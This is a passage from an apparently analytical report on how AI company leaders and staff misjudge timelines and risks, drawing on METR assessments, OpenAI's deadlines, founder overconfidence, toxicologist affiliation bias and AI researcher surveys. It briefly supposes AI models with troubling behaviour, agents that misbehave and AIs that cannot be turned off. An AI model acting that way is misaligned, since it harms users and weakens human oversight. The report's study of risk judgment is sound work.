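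METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the assessors estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors found most informative. Newer models keep adding to the effect. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Anthropic's Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people using its older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

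The programmers of early 2025 were therefore wrong about the tools they had, but the general belief that AI would speed up programming came true within about a year. It is less clear whether people now judge the size of the benefit correctly. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but creating only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group, possibly because they knew about the first trial. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them, and concluded that both were exaggerating.

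In a March 2026 survey, Anthropic staff gave a median estimate that they produced four times as much with AI as without it, compared with Kwa's figure of 2.5 times. The two figures measure slightly different things because Kwa counted only the gains from coding, so the gap may not be entirely due to error.

Individuals can also judge their own speed correctly and still overrate the benefit to their company. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a study of 718 firms, found that AI raised coding productivity but that some of the gain never reached the finished software because colleagues spent longer reviewing the code. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, cites data on 22,000 developers whose individual gains persisted while bugs and review times grew several times faster. Programmers see their extra output immediately, while other people deal with the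 bugs later.

### OpenAI's two deadlines

AI companies seldom publish forecasts that outsiders can score. OpenAI has set at least two dated goals, one for safety and one for capabilities.

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team, led by its co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike. The team was to solve the core technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than people within four years. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

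The July 2027 deadline hasn't passed, so OpenAI hasn't yet missed its goal. But *Research acceleration* (2026), published ten months before the deadline, says the company did not yet know how to get safely to AI that fully automates its own improvement and remains aligned, and could not assume that safety research would keep pace with capabilities. The original plan was to build an automated alignment researcher and let it do much of the work. OpenAI now aims to have an automated AI researcher, which it says could also work on alignment, by March 2028, eight months after the deadline for solving the problem.

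OpenAI did better on its capability goal. In autumn 2025, it said that it would have an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and on September 6, 2026 it reported that it had one. It defined the intern as a system that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and graded the result itself.

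OpenAI's evidence shows rapid progress. Its research agents became more successful between January and July at most levels of difficulty, and by mid-August they were working 3.1 days for every day worked by a person. However, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This is compatible with a definition that includes human direction, but a stricter definition might have changed the date. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that on the same weekend OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned of new dangers from the acceleration and called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily.

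Two goals at one company can't establish that forecasts for safety work miss by more than forecasts for capabilities. The goals also differed in time and difficulty. The safety goal allowed four years to solve a scientific problem that nobody knew how to solve, while the intern goal allowed about one year to improve on existing products. OpenAI called the 2023 goal extremely ambitious and said success wasn't guaranteed, so its leaders may have expected to miss it. The safety team's leaders later left and OpenAI disbanded the team, so the likely failure partly reflects the company's priorities and doesn't necessarily show that it misjudged how long the work would take.

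There is still some reason to suspect that safety research overruns its forecasts by more than capability work does. In the second study by Buehler and colleagues, students whose project was due in an average of 12.9 days expected to finish in 5.9 and took 11. Only 39% finished by the date they had predicted, but 81% met the deadline, which seems to have determined when they worked. A product launch gives capability work a similar external deadline, with pressure from customers and rivals. Open-ended safety research often has no such deadline, so it may run later. Safety testing before a release does have one, but a team running late might meet it by testing less. Comparing teams' internal target dates with their actual finish dates, for both kinds of work, would be a much better test than comparing two public announcements.

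Forecasts can also underestimate capabilities. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. That was her median forecast, and she gave only a 20% chance to anything above about 40 hours. Less than two months later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she raised her guess to over 100 hours. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, although that figure was very uncertain.

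Cotra started from the past trend, as critics of the planning fallacy recommend, but she underestimated progress because it was speeding up. She was also forecasting other people's work, and in the last of Buehler and colleagues' studies, observers overestimated how long other people would take. One forecaster's revision is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that every AI forecast is too optimistic about speed.

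### How a wrong schedule hides a risk

A team that expects to fix a model's troubling behavior quickly may leave the model in use. Suppose the behavior has a 1% chance of causing a serious incident in each week of use, and the company would withdraw the model if it thought the total risk was above 5%. If the team promises a fix in two weeks, the total risk over that time is about 2%, so the company keeps the model in use.

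The fix fails. The team blames a faulty test server, which it has since repaired, and promises another fix in two weeks. The risk again looks like 2%. If four fixes fail and the fifth works, the model has been in use for ten weeks at a total risk of nearly 10%, which the company would have rejected if anyone had presented it at the start. Everyone knew the weekly risk, and the only mistake was in predicting when the fix would be ready.

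Expecting a quick fix can also discourage other precautions. A team might not build a temporary safeguard that takes three weeks if it thinks the problem will be gone in two. It might treat new reports of the behavior as part of a problem it is already solving, even if they suggest the problem is worse than it thought.

Over longer periods, underestimating how long safety work will take is more dangerous if developers also overestimate how long capabilities will take. A company might expect a dangerous capability in 18 months and plan to finish the safeguards for it in 12. If the safeguards overrun in the same proportion as the students' theses, they will take almost 20 months. If the capability also arrives in 12 months, the company will have it for nearly eight months without the safeguards.

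## Founders, inventors and executives

A company's leaders usually make the final decision to release a model, and at AI companies those leaders are often the founders. They may judge differently from the students and programmers in earlier studies, since starting a company takes unusual confidence, and running a large one may too. Researchers have therefore asked founders and managers about their prospects and compared their answers with typical outcomes.

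### New owners and their odds

Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988), in *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success*, surveyed 2,994 Americans who had started or bought a small business, typically about a year earlier. The owners had a lot at stake, since half had invested at least $20,000 and the median owner worked 60 hours a week or more. On average, they put their own odds of success at 8.1 out of 10 and the odds for "any business like yours" at 5.9. A third put their own odds at 10 out of 10.

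Earlier research had found that, at best, about half of new businesses lasted five years under the same owner. The owners overestimated their own odds by 3.1 points compared with a benchmark of 5 out of 10. Of that, 0.9 points came from overestimating the odds for businesses like theirs, and 2.2 came from thinking their own business had better odds than those.

The statistical objection to Weinstein's surveys doesn't account for this. Some owners surely had better prospects than others, but if their estimates were honest and well informed, they would average out to the share of businesses that succeed. If half the businesses failed, then even if every owner who chose 10 out of 10 was right, three-quarters of the others failed. Those others had put their odds of success at about 7 out of 10.

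Cooper and colleagues suspected that people exaggerate the merits of a decision once they have made it, to relieve cognitive dissonance. The pattern could also come from selection among honest estimates, because people who expected to fail would not have gone into business. The survey can't separate the two explanations, because owners were surveyed only after they had committed. It also left "success" undefined, and an owner who sold at a profit after three years would count as a failure in some of the survival research.

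Other researchers compared people's forecasts with their later results. Using British data from 1990 to 1996, Arabsheibani and colleagues found that entrepreneurs were 4.6 times as likely to expect their finances to improve and then see them worsen as to make the opposite mistake. For employees the ratio was 2.9, so entrepreneurs seem more prone to an error that employees also make. The error doesn't extend to all their forecasts. Cassar reported in 2010 that 62% of American founders whose ventures began operating had overestimated their sales, but only 46% had overestimated how many people they would employ.

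The owners' confidence was also almost unrelated to how well they had prepared. Cooper and colleagues found that nine factors linked to success in earlier studies, such as education, starting capital and experience of the same trade, together explained about 1% of the variation in the odds owners gave themselves. The earlier studies were patchy, so the owners may have known of better reasons for confidence. Still, a board member probably can't infer much about how thoroughly an AI company tested a model from how sure its head feels about releasing it.

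### Carrying on after advice to stop

Leaders of AI companies sometimes have to decide whether to continue after an outside warning, and independent inventors face a similar choice on a smaller scale. *Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit* (Åstebro, Jeffrey and Adomdza, 2007) studied inventors whom experts had advised to drop their projects. The advice was a good guide to a project's prospects, but 29% of the inventors kept spending money and 51% kept spending time.

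The inventors were more optimistic and more overconfident in their own judgment than the general population, but only optimism was linked to carrying on. After the advice, optimists spent 166% more than pessimists, and inventors who had already spent more also went on to spend more. Adomdza's thesis, *Why Do Inventors Continue When Experts Say Stop?*, studied inventors who had consulted a Canadian evaluation agency and likewise found an effect for optimism but not for overconfidence. It also found an effect for the illusion of control, so some inventors may have accepted that the project was in trouble but thought they could fix it.

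If executives resemble these inventors, teaching them to doubt their judgment might help less than questioning their hopes for the product or their belief that they can fix it. But optimism was not randomly assigned, so the optimists may have had better inventions or more money to spare. Most inventors did stop spending money, and some of those who kept giving their time may have done so because they enjoyed the work.

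The effect of past spending, an example of escalation of commitment, also appears in decisions about software. In 2000, Mark Keil and colleagues reported matched laboratory experiments in Finland, the Netherlands and Singapore in which participants decided whether to continue a troubled software project. In all three countries, participants were more willing to continue when the project had already used more money and when they saw less risk in continuing.

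Persisting with a failing plan isn't always a mistake. Jessica Kwong, quoted in CUHK Business School's *Why do we like to cling to failing plans*, argues that it can be a strategy for carrying out long plans that leave some room for failure. Projects that have already used a lot of money also tend to be closer to completion, and a project that needs only a little more may be worth finishing even if its prospects have worsened. These arguments about cost give a company that has spent $500 million on training a model a good financial reason to try to rescue it, but the spending has no bearing on whether a troubling test result reflects a real danger.

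### Leaders compared with their employees

Studies of founders alone can't establish whether founders are unusual. Koudstaal, Sloof and Praag (2015), in *Are Entrepreneurs more Optimistic and Overconfident than Managers and Employees?*, gave the same measures to 2,058 entrepreneurs, managers and employees. On average, entrepreneurs were the most optimistic, both in temperament and in how they explained bad events. In the test of overconfidence, where participants could earn money for accuracy, entrepreneurs and managers were about equally overconfident, and both were more overconfident than employees.

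Chochoiek, Rosendahl Huber and Sloof (2025), in *Optimism and Overconfidence of Strategic Decision Makers*, ran a similar survey with 2,404 people. This time, entrepreneurs and managers were equally optimistic and equally likely to overestimate their own abilities. Both groups again scored higher than employees. The differences were much smaller when people judged the economy's prospects, so entrepreneurs and managers seem to be unusually hopeful mainly about themselves.

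These results suggest that replacing an AI company's founder with a professional manager would not make its leadership much more realistic. They could arise because confident people seek or win promotion, or because being in charge makes people confident. Experience on the job may not correct executives' overconfidence, because they make few decisions as large as releasing a new kind of model.

Several studies that measured attitudes to risk found little difference between entrepreneurs and wage earners, although entrepreneurs in *Risk, Uncertainty and Entrepreneurship* (Koudstaal, Sloof and van Praag, 2014) described themselves as less risk averse than managers and employees did. If these studies are right, founders start companies that will probably fail largely because they expect better odds, rather than because they like risk. Telling them that the odds are poor should then matter to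 them, provided they believe it.

### A market full of confident people

Founders have to judge how good their competitors are. In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, Camerer and Lovallo (1999) set up a small laboratory market to test whether people enter too readily when success depends on skill. Danková and Servátka (2019) repeated the experiment and describe its rules in *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*.

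Each session had 12 to 16 participants, who started every round with $10 each. The experimenters announced how many entrants the market could support, which was two, four, six or eight. Everyone then decided at the same moment whether to enter. People who stayed out kept their $10. The highest-ranked entrants, up to the announced number, shared $50, and the remaining entrants lost their $10. When there was room for four, for instance, the top four earned $20, $15, $10 and $5. As long as the market was full, the entrants' total profit was

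profit = 50 − 10(E − c)

where E is the number of entrants and c is the number the market could support. With room for four, nine entrants would make nothing between them, and a tenth would put the group into loss.

Chance decided the ranks in 12 of the rounds, and skill decided them in another 12, with a quiz on sport and current events as the test of skill in most sessions. Nobody learned their rank until the end. Because the same people played both kinds of round, a taste for gambling should have affected both equally. In every round, participants also forecast how many people would enter, and earned $1 if they were right.

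Camerer and Lovallo also varied the invitation. In half of the sessions, it said nothing about skill. In the other half, it said beforehand that pay would depend on the quiz and that someone very good might earn a considerable sum, so people who thought they were good at quizzes could volunteer. The average profit per round, in the original experiment and in Danková and Servátka's version, was:

| Invitation | Ranks set by | Camerer and Lovallo | Danková and Servátka |
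|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of skill | Chance | $19.79 | $25.21 |
| No mention of skill | Skill | $10.83 | $23.75 |
| Mentioned the quiz | Chance | $13.96 | $33.33 |
| Mentioned the quiz | Skill | −$13.13 | $28.54 |

In the original experiment, people entered more often when they were betting on their own skill. In sessions made up of quiz volunteers, this cost the group $27 a round, equivalent to about 2.7 extra entrants, compared with 0.9 in the other sessions. The volunteers had apparently forgotten that everyone else in the room had volunteered for the same reason, an error called reference group neglect. Camerer and Lovallo concluded from participants' forecasts of the number of entrants that people had anticipated the competition and entered mainly because they expected to do better than the average entrant.

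A student who beats 80% of other students at quizzes illustrates the error. In an ordinary group of 14, two or three of the other 13 would be better, so the student would finish third or fourth and make money in a market with room for four. If only the best 40% of students answered the invitation, half of the others would be better, and the same student, with the same skill, would finish seventh or eighth and lose $10.

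Founders of an AI company could make the same mistake about safety. They might leave a company they consider careless, hire people who share their concern, and compare themselves with the industry as a whole. If their rivals' founders did the same, each company could be more careful than the average developer but no more careful than its closest competitors. Each group of founders might then decide that the world would be safer with their own company in the lead, and more companies would join the race than any of them wanted.

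The comparison is imperfect because the quiz eventually produced a score, whereas companies have no agreed measure of who is safest and so have more room to favor themselves. Entrants to the game also lost only their own money, while an additional AI company may pressure all the others to test less, which would harm the public as well.

The experimental evidence is also weaker than Camerer and Lovallo's original study suggests. Six of its eight sessions had only male participants. Danková and Servátka recruited 59 men and 59 women in New Zealand and found little sign of either effect. Profits were slightly lower in the skill rounds, but this could have been due to chance, and volunteering for the quiz did not significantly widen the gap. Volunteers entered less often overall because the women among them mostly stayed out, which was sensible because those women did worse on the quiz than the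 men. A second experiment, which replaced the quiz with adding up numbers, showed no effect of volunteering.

Cain, Moore and Haran (2015), in *Making Sense of Overconfidence in Market Entry*, also found too many entrants when the task was easy and too few when it was hard, as Moore and Healy's work would predict. Chip Heath and Amos Tversky proposed in 1991 that people may like to bet on subjects they know well even if they don't overrate their chances. Reference group neglect is therefore a plausible reason why rival AI companies each consider themselves the safest, but the effect is not reliable enough to assume.

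### The bankers' own houses

Surveys and quizzes don't show whether leaders believe what they say. One way to find out is to look at what they do with their own money. A study of Wall Street did this, and it is the source of Bénabou's example of mortgage managers who bought houses near the peak of the market.

American house prices doubled between 2000 and 2006 and then fell by more than 30%, and many people suspected that bankers had sold mortgage securities knowing the crash was coming. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, used public records to trace the home purchases and sales of 400 mid-level managers from the guest list of the mortgage securities industry's 2006 conference. They compared the managers with 400 financial analysts who covered other industries and 400 lawyers who didn't specialize in property.

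A manager who expected a crash should have sold a house before it came, or at least avoided buying another. The researchers focused on purchases of second homes and moves to more expensive ones, because people often buy a first home when they start a family. In 2005, the managers made 12.1 such purchases per 100 homeowners, compared with 7.0 for the analysts and 8.2 for the lawyers. After adjustment for age and for owning several homes, the difference was statistically significant for the analysts but not for the lawyers. The differences in 2004 and 2006 were smaller. The managers also sold no more homes than the others during the boom.

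From 2000 to 2010, the managers' housing portfolios returned 4.5 percentage points less than the analysts' did, and 2.7 points of that gap came from when and where they bought and sold homes. Managers who issued the securities did worse with their own homes than those who bought securities for investors. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the issuers knew best how bad the mortgages were.

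Fortune's *Even housing bears bought big homes before the crash* (2013) objected that people who certainly foresaw the crash had bought houses too. John Paulson, who famously bet against the housing market, paid $12.8 million for a house in Southampton in 2006. Steve Eisman, another investor who bet on a crash, bought a New York apartment for nearly $7 million eight months before Lehman Brothers collapsed, and later sold it for just over $5 million without having lived there. Rich people evidently buy houses for reasons other than profit.

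The comparison groups answer much of this objection, since analysts and lawyers also like big houses. A home was also a much larger part of a mid-level manager's wealth than of Paulson's. Bonuses are a more serious problem, because people with more money buy more property. Among home buyers, the managers' average income rose 37% from the years before the boom to the boom itself, while the analysts' rose 16%. Cheng and colleagues checked whether the managers had bought cautiously for their income, as they should have if they expected the bonuses to end. They found no clear sign of this, but their income data were noisy.

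The study is good evidence that most of these managers did not see a general crash coming. It doesn't show why, since self-persuasion, selection into the job and an honest mistake are all consistent with the results. The managers also weren't subprime borrowers, so some could have known that the loans they packaged were bad and still trusted the market for the kinds of homes they bought.

Penalties have less effect on people who sincerely believe a risk is low. A cynical banker might behave better if bad loans cost the banker money, but a sincere one already expects the loans to do well and so has less reason to change. Cheng and colleagues accordingly warned that changing pay might not be enough to prevent another crisis.

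### What AI executives' private choices could reveal

An equivalent test for AI executives would need a private choice that would harm them if their product is dangerous and that they would have few other reasons to make. Most of the obvious choices don't meet both conditions.

Company shares are a poor guide even to ordinary risks, because loyalty affects how employees trade them, and for the worst risks they reveal nothing at all. Say an executive holds shares worth W and thinks there is a probability p that AI will kill everyone. If the shares are expected to grow by a factor g compared with cash, then

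value of keeping the shares = (1 − p) × g × W

value of selling them = (1 − p) × W

The executive should keep the shares whenever g is above 1, whatever p is, because money is equally useless in either form after a catastrophe. An executive who puts the risk at 30% would make the same choice as one who puts it at 0.1%.

Saving little for old age is just as ambiguous, since an executive might do it because they expect disaster or because they expect AI to make everyone rich. A remote shelter stocked with food would suggest fear of something, but that might be a pandemic or a war. It also wouldn't show that the executive thinks their own company is adding to the danger. They may believe that others would build the technology anyway and that their company makes the outcome slightly better.

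The permissions that staff give their company's AI agents at home would be more informative, because an agent that can read someone's email, spend their money and delete their files could harm them if it misbehaved. Researchers could compare employees who had read the logs of a troubling test with colleagues in similar jobs who hadn't. If those who had read the logs called the test faulty at work but sharply limited the agents on their own computers, they would look insincere, whereas if they gave the agents as much freedom as their colleagues did, they probably meant what they said.

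This test would have its own weaknesses. People who read such logs may know more about how to use agents safely, and might limit them out of habit. The test would also measure beliefs about lost files and stolen money, not about disasters that affect millions of strangers. And outsiders could not collect the data from public records, as they could for houses, because no such records exist. A company could run the test on itself, or ask its staff to bet anonymously on whether a model will cause a given kind of incident within a year of release.

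### When optimism is useful

Starting a company can be a reasonable bet rather than a sign of bias, even if most new ventures fail. A founder with a 20% chance of multiplying their money by ten can expect an average return of double the stake. But a founder with those odds who reports an 80% chance of success in a survey is still overoptimistic.

Optimism may also make success more likely. Cooper and colleagues suggested that it helps owners sustain their long hours and get through setbacks. Herz, Schunk and Zehnder (2012) note that field studies have linked overconfidence among managers to more innovation. Society may gain from this innovation even when the founders lose, because customers get new products while the founders and their investors bear most of the losses from failure.

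Overestimating the chance of success can be defended because it gives people more reason to work at succeeding. That defense doesn't apply to underestimating a danger, which gives them less reason to guard against it, as with Akerlof and Dickens's worker who sees no need for safety equipment. And when an AI product harms the public, most of the harm falls on people other than its founders.

The people in these studies were judging whether a business, an investment or their own performance would do well, not how much harm they might do to others. A founder who overestimates how powerful the company's next model will be may even overestimate its dangers for the same reason. But optimism about the business can also lead to a risky release without changing anyone's estimate of the risk. If executives correctly estimate a 5% chance of a serious incident, but accept it because they expect the product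 to make $10 billion when a realistic forecast is $2 billion, they have taken a risk that they might otherwise have refused.

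## Surveys of experts and AI company staff

Unlike founders and bankers, who were mostly judging their own prospects, toxicologists judge how dangerous a substance is to other people. Many of them work for companies that make or sell such substances, while others with the same training work in universities and government, so a survey can compare how much danger each group sees. AI researchers are similarly divided between companies and universities, and a few surveys now cover them too.

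### Toxicologists and animal tests

*Intuitive Toxicology*, by Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, summarizes a survey of 170 American toxicologists, first published in 1992. Toxicologists who worked in industry saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did. Neil and colleagues called this an affiliation bias. The term describes a difference in experts' risk judgments that is associated with who employs them, whatever its cause. It doesn't show which group is right.

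The most suggestive answers concern animal tests, the profession's main evidence of harm. Industry toxicologists were somewhat more confident than other toxicologists that these tests predict effects on people, but less confident that people were at risk when the question specified that a test had found evidence of cancer. If they had simply thought poorly of animal tests, they should have expressed more doubt on the general question too.

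Two later surveys looked for the same pattern. Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, in *Intuitive Toxicology II*, received answers from 150 of the 490 members of Canada's toxicology society in 1993. Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues (1996), in *Evaluating Chemical Risks*, received 312 from the 857 members of the British society. Both surveys asked whether an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's. They also asked whether evidence that a chemical causes cancer in animals makes it reasonably sure to cause cancer in humans. The percentages who agreed were:

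| Survey | Statement | Industry | Academics | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Cancer in animals means cancer in humans | 22 | 49 | 53 |
| Canada | Animal reactions predict human ones | 68 | 72 | 68 |
| Canada | Cancer in animals means cancer in humans | 42 | 58 | 56 |
| Britain | Animal reactions predict human ones | 52 | 37 | 50 |
| Britain | Cancer in animals means cancer in humans | 30 | 39 | 35 |

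The reversal is clear only in Britain, where industry toxicologists were 15 points ahead of academics on the general statement and 10 points behind on cancer. In Canada they were roughly level with the others on the general statement. The American reversal was probably slight, since the later papers describe the American sectors as differing only on cancer. But in all three countries, industry toxicologists had the least faith in a test that had found cancer.

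Toxicologists can honestly accept the general statement and reject the one about cancer. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 chemicals cause cancer in people, and that an animal test detects 45 of them but also flags 190 of the 950 harmless ones. The test classifies 805 of the 1,000 chemicals correctly, which makes it fairly reliable. But only 45 of its 235 positive results (19%) are correct, so nobody should be reasonably sure that a chemical it flags will cause cancer in people. Most toxicologists did think positive results mislead. In Britain, 86% agreed that animal studies overestimate cancer risks to humans because some of the effects occur only at high doses.

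The same arithmetic could explain why industry toxicologists doubt a cancer finding more than academics do. If they mostly test products that have already passed some screening, perhaps only 10 in 1,000 cause cancer. The test would still be right about 80% of the time, but only 9 of its 207 positive results (4%) would be correct. Industry toxicologists who generalized from their own work would then agree with academics about animal tests in general but disagree about cancer, as they did in Canada. This would not explain why industry toxicologists in Britain trusted animal tests more than academics did.

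Commercial stake doesn't fully explain the differences among the British groups either. Government toxicologists, who had no product to defend, also trusted the tests much less when the result was cancer, while academics' trust hardly changed. Industry and government toxicologists had more practical experience of assessing risks than academics, which may have made them wary of positive results. The British gap between industry and academics over cancer could also be due to chance, because it compares only about 116 people with about 82. The American gap of 27 points is harder to attribute to chance.

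Slovic and colleagues also found that British men were more likely than women to trust animal tests in general, but less likely to believe a cancer finding. Industry respondents differed from academics in the same way, and women made up 38% of the academics but only 23% of the industry group. However, even if men and women had differed by 20 points on each statement, the difference in gender mix would have produced a gap of only 3 points between the sectors.

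The British toxicologists also rated 29 hazards, and some of the largest gaps are hard to explain by loyalty to an employer. Academics were more likely than industry toxicologists to see a moderate or high risk in prescription drugs and in chemical pollution at work, where industry has an obvious interest. But they were also more likely to see one in alcohol and suntanning, by more than 15 points each, and a toxicologist at a chemical company gains little by believing that suntanning is safe. Industry may attract people who are less easily alarmed, or working there may make people less easily alarmed about everything, but a one-time survey can't be used to distinguish the two.

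Toxicologists can judge the same evidence differently. Slovic and colleagues showed the 312 toxicologists in the British group a summary of four real studies in which male and female rats and mice had received the same unnamed chemical, and asked how strong the evidence of cancer was in each. Only eight gave the same four ratings as an official American panel that had already rated the studies.

### Nuclear waste and a new kind of safety test

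Affiliation bias also appears outside toxicology. For *Politics and scientific expertise*, Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993) surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers about environmental risks. Those in universities and in state or local government tended to see more danger in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than business consultants, federal employees and staff of private research laboratories. Life scientists also saw more danger than physicists, chemists and engineers, but the link with employers held regardless of field.

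Federal employees sided with the consultants, so profit can't be the whole explanation. The federal government was responsible for disposing of the waste, so its staff may have had a different kind of stake, or they may have known more about the safeguards. Some of the disagreement was also about values. The groups differed over whether it is acceptable to impose a risk on people who haven't consented to it, and people can disagree about that even when their estimates of the risk are identical.

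Ford, Ågerstrand and colleagues, in *Perceptions about the use of behavioral (eco)toxicology to protect human health*, surveyed 166 scientists from 27 countries in 2023. They asked whether pollutants change how animals and people behave, and whether safety assessments should include tests for this. The percentages who agreed were:

| Statement | Industry | Academics | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
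| Contaminants can affect wildlife behavior | 94 | 100 | 97 |
| Contaminants are affecting wildlife behavior | 52 | 91 | 77 |
| Behavioral experiments are reliable | 30 | 76 | 68 |
| Regulators should consider behavioral results | 30 | 80 | 91 |
| We understand the risks to wildlife and human behavior | 7 | 29 | 21 |

Almost everyone accepted that contaminants can affect wildlife, but the sectors differed on whether contaminants are already doing so. Only one of the 46 industry scientists disagreed that they are, and the rest of those who didn't agree were neutral or said they didn't know. Industry scientists were also the least likely to think that anyone understands the risks. They were finding the evidence too weak to act on more than they were declaring pollutants safe.

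Those two positions have much the same effect for a product already on the market or an AI model with a release date. If a team calls a troubling test result inconclusive, a company that releases models unless someone proves a danger can release the model without anyone having judged it safe.

Industry has a financial reason to doubt these tests. Regulators usually base their limits on the most sensitive result available, so a more sensitive kind of test could lead to tighter limits or a ban. In the University of Portsmouth's *New research exposes divide between industry scientists and academic scientists* (2025), Ford worries that companies fear the cost and what they might find. Drug companies already use behavioral tests to develop their own products.

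But the doubts have some scientific support. Ford and colleagues cite a review of 814 studies in which only two of 17 common tests for anxiety in mice reliably detected the effects of anti-anxiety drugs. Academics who study behavior may have a stake too, because they would like regulators to use their methods.

Experience with behavioral tests explains about a fifth of the gap between academic and industry scientists. Of the scientists who had worked with the tests, 76% considered them reliable, compared with 42% of the rest. Two-thirds of the academics had such experience, but only 40% of the industry scientists did. If experience were the only factor, about 65% of academics and 56% of industry scientists would have called the tests reliable. The actual figures were 76% and 30%.

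### AI researchers in companies and universities

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. One question was how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% in both industry and academia. Answers differed more by the region where people had taken their first degree, with a median of 10% for Asia and 5% for Europe and North America.

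These answers are three years old, from when GPT-4 was new. They are still useful for checking whether the AI field has the affiliation bias found in toxicology, and at the time it apparently did not.

People in industry were slightly more optimistic about the benefits than academics were. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to divide 100% among five possible long-run outcomes of AI that could outperform humans at every task. The median probability of an extremely good outcome was 12.75% in industry and 10% in academia, and the median for a moderately good outcome was 30% in industry and 25% in academia. The two groups' medians for bad and extremely bad outcomes were identical. If the difference is real, people in industry might accept a risk that academics would refuse, even if both groups thought it equally large, because people in industry expect greater benefits.

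Two groups can have the same median even when their answers differ widely. If five people answer 1, 1, 5, 30 and 50%, and five others answer 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6%, both groups have a median of 5%. People also find these probabilities hard to estimate. When Grace and colleagues asked a random subset of respondents about humans losing control of advanced AI, the median rose to 10%, even though this danger is narrower than the one in the original question and so can't be more likely. A survey this sensitive to wording could easily miss a modest difference between employers. The industry group could also include researchers from companies that didn't train frontier models.

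Only 15% of the people Grace and colleagues contacted took part. The researchers described the topic vaguely in the invitations and offered $50, partly to avoid attracting only people with strong views. They looked for response bias and found none that would change the results much. But a comparison between sectors can be biased if worry about AI affects who responds in one sector more than in the other.

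Suppose 30% of company researchers and 50% of academics put the risk at 10% or more. If worried company researchers are twice as likely to respond as unworried ones, while academics respond regardless of their views, then 46% of company responses will come from worried researchers, and the survey will show a gap of 4 points instead of 20. If worried company researchers are instead less likely to respond, perhaps because they fear their employer would find out, the survey will exaggerate the gap.

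Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts why they were or weren't worried. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 5. The averages for five of the statements were:

| Statement | Industry | Academics | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 3.57 | 3.27 | 1.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 3.50 | 3.09 | 2.57 |
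| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 2.71 | 2.93 | 1.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 1.86 | 2.29 | 2.14 |
| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 3.71 | 3.95 | 4.71 |

Industry respondents were a little more inclined than academics to call the risks overstated. But they were also a little less inclined to think that people can always turn an AI off, and they objected least of any group to safety work. None of these differences means much, because the industry group was tiny. It apparently had 14 members, and the safety researcher group seven, since every industry average in the table is a multiple of 1/14 and every safety researcher average is a multiple of 1/7.

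The gap between the safety researchers and everyone else is too large to dismiss in this way. Selection probably explains much of it, since people tend to take up safety research because they are already worried. Most of the safety researchers in the sample also came from a single fellowship program in Cambridge. Field found that people who knew more technical terms from safety research were somewhat less likely to call the risks overstated, and suggested that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. That may be right, but worried people also have more reason to read about the subject.

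### Expecting more from the technology

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. The group included seven who worked at frontier AI companies, four who used to, and nine academics. The interviews were about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI repeatedly develops better AI, faster each time, until the process can continue without people.

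Twenty of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more skeptical than frontier company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. Based on toxicology, one would expect the company researchers to be more skeptical.

Company researchers may see stronger evidence, including models that outsiders can't use. But they can believe in explosive growth without believing that their employer is doing something dangerous. The belief can also be pleasant, because it makes their work seem historic and the company's shares seem cheap. Motivated reasoning could therefore push company staff towards the extreme scenario as easily as away from it. An employee might expect AI to transform the world within five years and still be too confident that the company can control it.

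The sample was also skewed toward people who took the idea seriously. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, some of whom they found by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement and intelligence explosions. They also asked early participants to recommend others who might have thought deeply about the subject or might disagree with them. The real divide between academics and company researchers could be wider than the one in the sample, because the academics who agreed to an interview may have been less skeptical than academics in general. It could also be narrower, because the company researchers who agreed may have been unusually interested in extreme scenarios.

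Half of the 20 participants who gave a clear view expected companies to keep models that can greatly speed up AI research for their own use. A fifth expected a public release. Some participants worried that outsiders would then know less about the risks. If a company keeps its strongest model to itself, outside experts can't examine the model and correct the staff's mistaken risk judgments, so staff bias matters more.

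### Worry about AI and worry about one's own model

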